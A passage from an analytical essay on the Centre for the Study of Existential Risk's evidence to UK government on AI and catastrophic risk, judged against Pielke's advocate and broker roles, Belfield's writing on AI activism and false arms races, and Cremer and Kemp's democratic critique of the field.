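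The arithmetic is right if the annual risk stays constant, since 1 − (1 − 0.0117)^77 is about 0.60. But 0.0117 is the top of the range, and at half that rate the chance over a 77-year lifetime falls to about 36 per cent. A nuclear war also need not cause human extinction or a permanent collapse, so the example is a stronger argument for planning against global catastrophes than against existential ones. That is still a good reason to reject the government's position, since a state can hardly ignore such a war just because humanity might survive it.

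On AI the authors were far more specific than Beard had been in 2017. They wanted the government to:

- build its own capacity to track progress in AI research and the effects of AI systems in use, and keep the core data and tools in public hands;
- support outside audits, the sharing of information about AI incidents, and rewards for people who find safety problems;
- provide £35 million a year of computing power for socially useful applications and safety research;
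- keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons;
- change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which set the bar close to human-level intelligence and so covered almost nothing real.

They predicted that without public monitoring, companies would increasingly know things the government did not, and would pay for measurements that suited their own interests. They also asked for research funding and for researchers to work temporarily in government. CSER stood to gain from both proposals, though they may well be good ideas.

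It is harder to trace what became of this advice. A select committee publishes each submission and cites it by name, while the Cabinet Office reported on its consultation mostly in general terms. In the 2022 response to the Lords, for instance, it listed the countries respondents most often wanted Britain to learn from. Several of the proposals, including the computing fund, also came from *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, so a close match in later policy would not show that CSER in particular had influenced it.

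The result on the central complaint was disappointing, because the public risk register still left out very unlikely disasters when Hilton reviewed it in 2025. The government did create an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its testing of advanced models resembles part of the monitoring that Maas and colleagues had asked for. But by then ChatGPT had made AI a concern for governments around the world, and many other people were calling for similar bodies.

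On biosecurity, too, Maas and colleagues and the Lords committee both called for an updated national strategy, but the government had already promised one in its Integrated Review. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, by Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, presented joint evidence from CSER and another Cambridge group on what the biological security strategy should contain.

### How the requests on AI changed

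Between 2017 and 2021 the centre's researchers moved from asking whether government should intervene in AI to proposing how. Beard had treated intervention as a possible danger as well as a remedy. By early 2021 Avin and colleagues wanted arms control and auditing, and by that September Maas and colleagues had proposed a list of institutions and given some costs.

Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote both 2021 submissions, later left for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that had helped CSER reach the Cabinet Office. As its head of AI policy, Whittlestone co-wrote evidence to a House of Commons inquiry that opened in 2022. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* page, CLTR asked the government to consider regulation that cut across sectors and anticipated extreme risks, "especially as capabilities advance". In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues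 had hoped that better monitoring would let the government act early and with a lighter touch than regulation. The later evidence was CLTR's, not CSER's, but it shows that Whittlestone had come to think monitoring might not be enough.

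## Should researchers campaign, advise or stay neutral?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished several roles experts can play in politics. An issue advocate argues for one policy or a narrow range of policies. An honest broker sets out the available options, including ones the broker dislikes, and leaves the choice to politicians. Pielke regarded both as legitimate. He objected to what he called stealth advocacy, in which an expert pushes a preferred policy while claiming only to report the science.

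Pielke's distinction between advocates and brokers is a useful independent standard for judging CSER's work, although he was not writing about the centre. Researchers who help to draft a bill are advocates, because a bill puts a single policy into legal language. Those who answer a committee's questions can be advocates or brokers. Beard came fairly close to brokering in 2017 evidence on AI, which included a warning that government intervention could do harm as well as good. Maas and colleagues were advocates when they asked for a public computing fund, even though the Cabinet Office had invited proposals. An inquiry that hears many advocates can still get a fair picture of the options if the witnesses do not all think alike.

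### Advice or lobbying?

In its REF case study, the University of Cambridge attributed CSER's influence to the centre's "research and lobbying activity". The APPG for Future Generations, whose secretariat CSER hosted, wrote in its first impact report that it was "not a lobby group". It said it gave non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future, and that it affected the world only through them.

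The two statements are about different bodies and were meant for different readers. The university wrote for assessors who reward effects on policy, while the secretariat needed the trust of MPs and peers from every party. Even so, the secretariat's strategy is hard to reconcile with its disclaimer. The secretariat planned to change policy by researching proposals, recruiting members and campaigning, and one of its two main projects was the campaign for a Future Generations Act.

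"Non-partisan" was accurate, since the group worked with all parties. But the secretariat also promised "impartial education, support and advice", and it was not impartial about policy when it spent a quarter of its staff time promoting a bill. This was lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word, and the university's phrase describes it better. It was not stealth advocacy, because the secretariat listed the campaign in the same report.

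The group's events are harder to classify. It held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, and the University of Cambridge names four CSER researchers who spoke at them. Beard, one of the four, also wrote the report on the series. An honest broker would have made sure that members heard from experts who disagreed with the centre.

Before the December 2019 general election, researchers at CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute signed a letter to party leaders and their manifesto writers. According to the APPG for Future Generations, this was partly an attempt to work out whether and how researchers should approach the prime minister's office. A last-minute veto disrupted the plan. The group's secretariat did not say in its report whose veto it was, and had no evidence that the letter influenced any manifesto.

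Labour and the Greens promised a Future Generations Bill at that election. The secretariat described the promises as "independent of us", but said it expected the group had contributed. Writing to every party kept the researchers non-partisan, but asking for manifesto commitments is advocacy. The veto suggests that the people involved had not agreed on how close to get to party politics.

### How experts gain influence

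Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used a much broader category than either of Pielke's. His definition of activism covers private discussions with decision-makers, submissions to government inquiries, setting standards, public campaigns, boycotts and strikes. Beard's cautious evidence to the Lords and a walkout at Google would both count. The definition therefore doesn't help decide where advice should stop, but Belfield's aim was to explain why AI researchers and campaigners had recently won some victories and to judge whether they would keep winning.

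His first explanation was that they formed an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a subject and a common policy aim. Nuclear strategists had played this part before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Belfield took five conditions for such a community's success from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
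- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what they want.
- The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early, or while the questions are still technical.
- They have credibility, and are more united and certain than their opponents.

Belfield judged that AI researchers largely met all five, with some weak points. For instance, nobody had data on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons, because no army had yet used them. He also thought people who favoured working with the military might prove more united than those who opposed it.

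The conditions also fit CSER's experience fairly well. The Lords agreed to examine risk planning after Covid-19 had made the subject prominent, and Rees gave the centre unusual access. The Future Generations Bill had support in Parliament, but it would have imposed duties the government did not want.

Belfield's second explanation was bargaining power. Most people who work on AI are employees, and in 2020 their employers could not easily replace them. Even specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and two months later Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield thought Google was vulnerable partly because it relies on the public to use its services. Palantir, a data company with a few large clients, had less to fear from bad publicity. At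 all these companies, few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which weakened their position.

This argument hardly applies to Parliament. Google's engineers have leverage because the company loses something when they leave, but a minister can usually ignore a Cambridge researcher without consequence. CSER therefore had to rely on persuasion and personal connections to influence Westminster.

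### Did the window of influence shrink?

Belfield expected AI to become less novel and more political, and the terms of debate to harden. "The window of influence may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close," he wrote. He thought it would probably stay open because the subject would remain complex and technical advances would keep creating new policy problems.

In the United States, the debate did become more political. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. In July his administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the plan treats AI as a contest with a single victor. It called for fewer regulatory barriers and discouraged states from making their own rules.

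Companies also began spending heavily on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it stays independent of the candidates. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, the super PAC raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda. Meta launched two super PACs of its own.

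Belfield foresaw the politicisation, but not that so much of the opposition would come from inside what he called the AI community. In 2020 he listed OpenAI among the groups that the community had set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society. He also said it was an open question whether the community would stay united, and by 2026 its most powerful members were pursuing different aims.

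Access to the US government depended on who was in office. Under President Biden, several people from think tanks concerned with AI risk took senior posts. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. Transformer names him among those behind the 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Trump's advisers came mainly from technology companies and investment firms.

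The window did not close, however. Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill event in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, and the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on the subject. In Britain, researchers probably had more opportunity after 2020 than before, because the government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Belfield was right about the direction in Washington, but he set no date or measure for "shrinking", so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

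The military evidence is less favourable to Belfield's argument about bargaining power. He had suggested that AI workers could delay the military use of AI by acting as a "veto player", a group that must agree before a change can happen. But the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Even if Google's staff could stop Google from doing military work, the Pentagon could buy from a company less exposed to public opinion. Belfield also did not consider that AI might take over some of the researchers' own work, which would make them easier to replace.

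### Experts who wrongly believed they were in a race

Experts' influence does little good if they are mistaken. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) describes two men who helped speed up an arms race because they thought an enemy was ahead.

The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. But Germany had decided against a comparable programme in June 1942, because it would take too long and use scarce materials.

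In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, while the United States had about 40. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working on the wrong problem.

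Belfield suggested that scientists' support brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by about five years. These figures are guesses, and other people and events clearly mattered too, since Roosevelt approved the bomb programme more than two years after Einstein's 1939 letter to him.

Belfield feared that AI researchers would make the same mistake about China and support a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He advised them to check that a rival programme exists and to be wary of secrecy, which had sustained both myths. In 1944 Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

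Belfield's last advice to scientists was not to give up their power too easily. One reader objected that Szilárd had used his power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts can use their power by refusing to join the calls for a programme, and again by leaving once they learn that its premise is false.

Other readers accused him of hindsight, arguing that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified the project. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the scientists were arguably right to begin. The stronger lesson comes from 1944, when almost everyone kept working even though the facts had changed. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen cases that supported his view and barely mentioned the opposite error, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb.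 Belfield answered that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure how often each error happens.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had already studied how people talk about an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated both a race and talk of one as risks, since either could lead developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They discussed how researchers should respond and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

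By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also wrote *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* for a wider readership, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

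The Transformer article draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and two others. They point out that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and that its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme. They also describe how American companies used the supposed race to argue for contracts and against regulation. In 2017, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

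This is good evidence against a large public programme, but weaker evidence against a secret one. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious commitment to explore ways of developing it. A company can also profit from a true warning. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would still hold if China joined the race later. He fears that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, because each side may start racing if it believes the other already has.

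Both men were writing about particular cases and did not offer a general theory of how academics should behave in politics. On this subject Ó hÉigeartaigh is an advocate in Pielke's sense, though he wants to change how governments see a problem.

### Donors, networks and democratic control

Some of the people who shaped the American policy that Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises came from his own field. An article in Transformer traces part of the Biden administration's thinking to a group of donors and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer's editor co-wrote the paper behind the article.

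The donors evidently did not dictate one opinion, since they funded people on both sides of the argument. The narrower objection still holds, because the policy, the criticism of it and the magazine that published the criticism all came from a small circle. CSER has similar ties through Tallinn's seed money and the parliamentary group's donors.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the fullest academic case against the field's influence in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. They argued that the field's most influential tradition rests on three unusual beliefs: that people should explore becoming a more advanced kind of being, that morality requires the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive now. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted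 even the broad family of moral theories that includes the second belief.

They called the field elitist because its members are very unrepresentative of the population yet influence decisions that affect everyone. They anticipated the reply that researchers are scholars and do not decide anything, and answered that scholars in the field were deliberately seeking influence and getting it. Boris Johnson had cited the philosopher Toby Ord while prime minister, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing researchers' advice to the British government.

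Cremer and Kemp also warned that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. During the Cold War, the danger of nuclear attack led the United States to give one person the authority to launch its nuclear weapons and to keep information about them secret. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing existential risk, and ordinary people to approve those proposals before they took effect. They cited theoretical work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and citizens' assemblies that had recommended far-reaching climate policies. Neither kind of evidence shows that an assembly would give better advice on a subject such as laboratory safety, although involving one would give the policy a better claim to public consent.

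The criticism about moral beliefs applies only loosely to CSER's work in Westminster. People can want a risk register that looks five years ahead without holding an unusual view of the far future. Cremer and Kemp's list of the few alternatives to the dominant tradition includes the three-part analysis of risk that Avin and colleagues recommended to the Lords. Beard's complaint that outsiders could not check a secret risk assessment was also a request for more democratic scrutiny.

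The charge about privileged access is harder to rebut. CSER had its best results in the House of Lords, whose members are unelected and where Rees, Bird and Browne all sat. That weakens the defence that its researchers only advised and Parliament decided, with MPs accountable to voters.

Belfield was dismissive of at least one critic of the field, commenting online as HaydnBelfield that a recorded talk seemed to focus more on "pathologising" research on global risks than on engaging with its substance. He was not replying to Cremer and Kemp, who discussed the substance at length.

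Cremer and Kemp also thought the field asked for too little. If new technology causes most of the danger, they wrote, researchers should ask more often how to stop that technology. Ord had recommended research on making advanced AI safe, when he could have called for a moratorium or public control over its development. Many in the field replied that nobody could halt the technology. Cremer and Kemp found no good evidence for this, and noted that the same researchers were more willing to support bans in biology. CSER's 2021 AI proposals were open to the same criticism, since Maas and colleagues did not ask for a halt to development.
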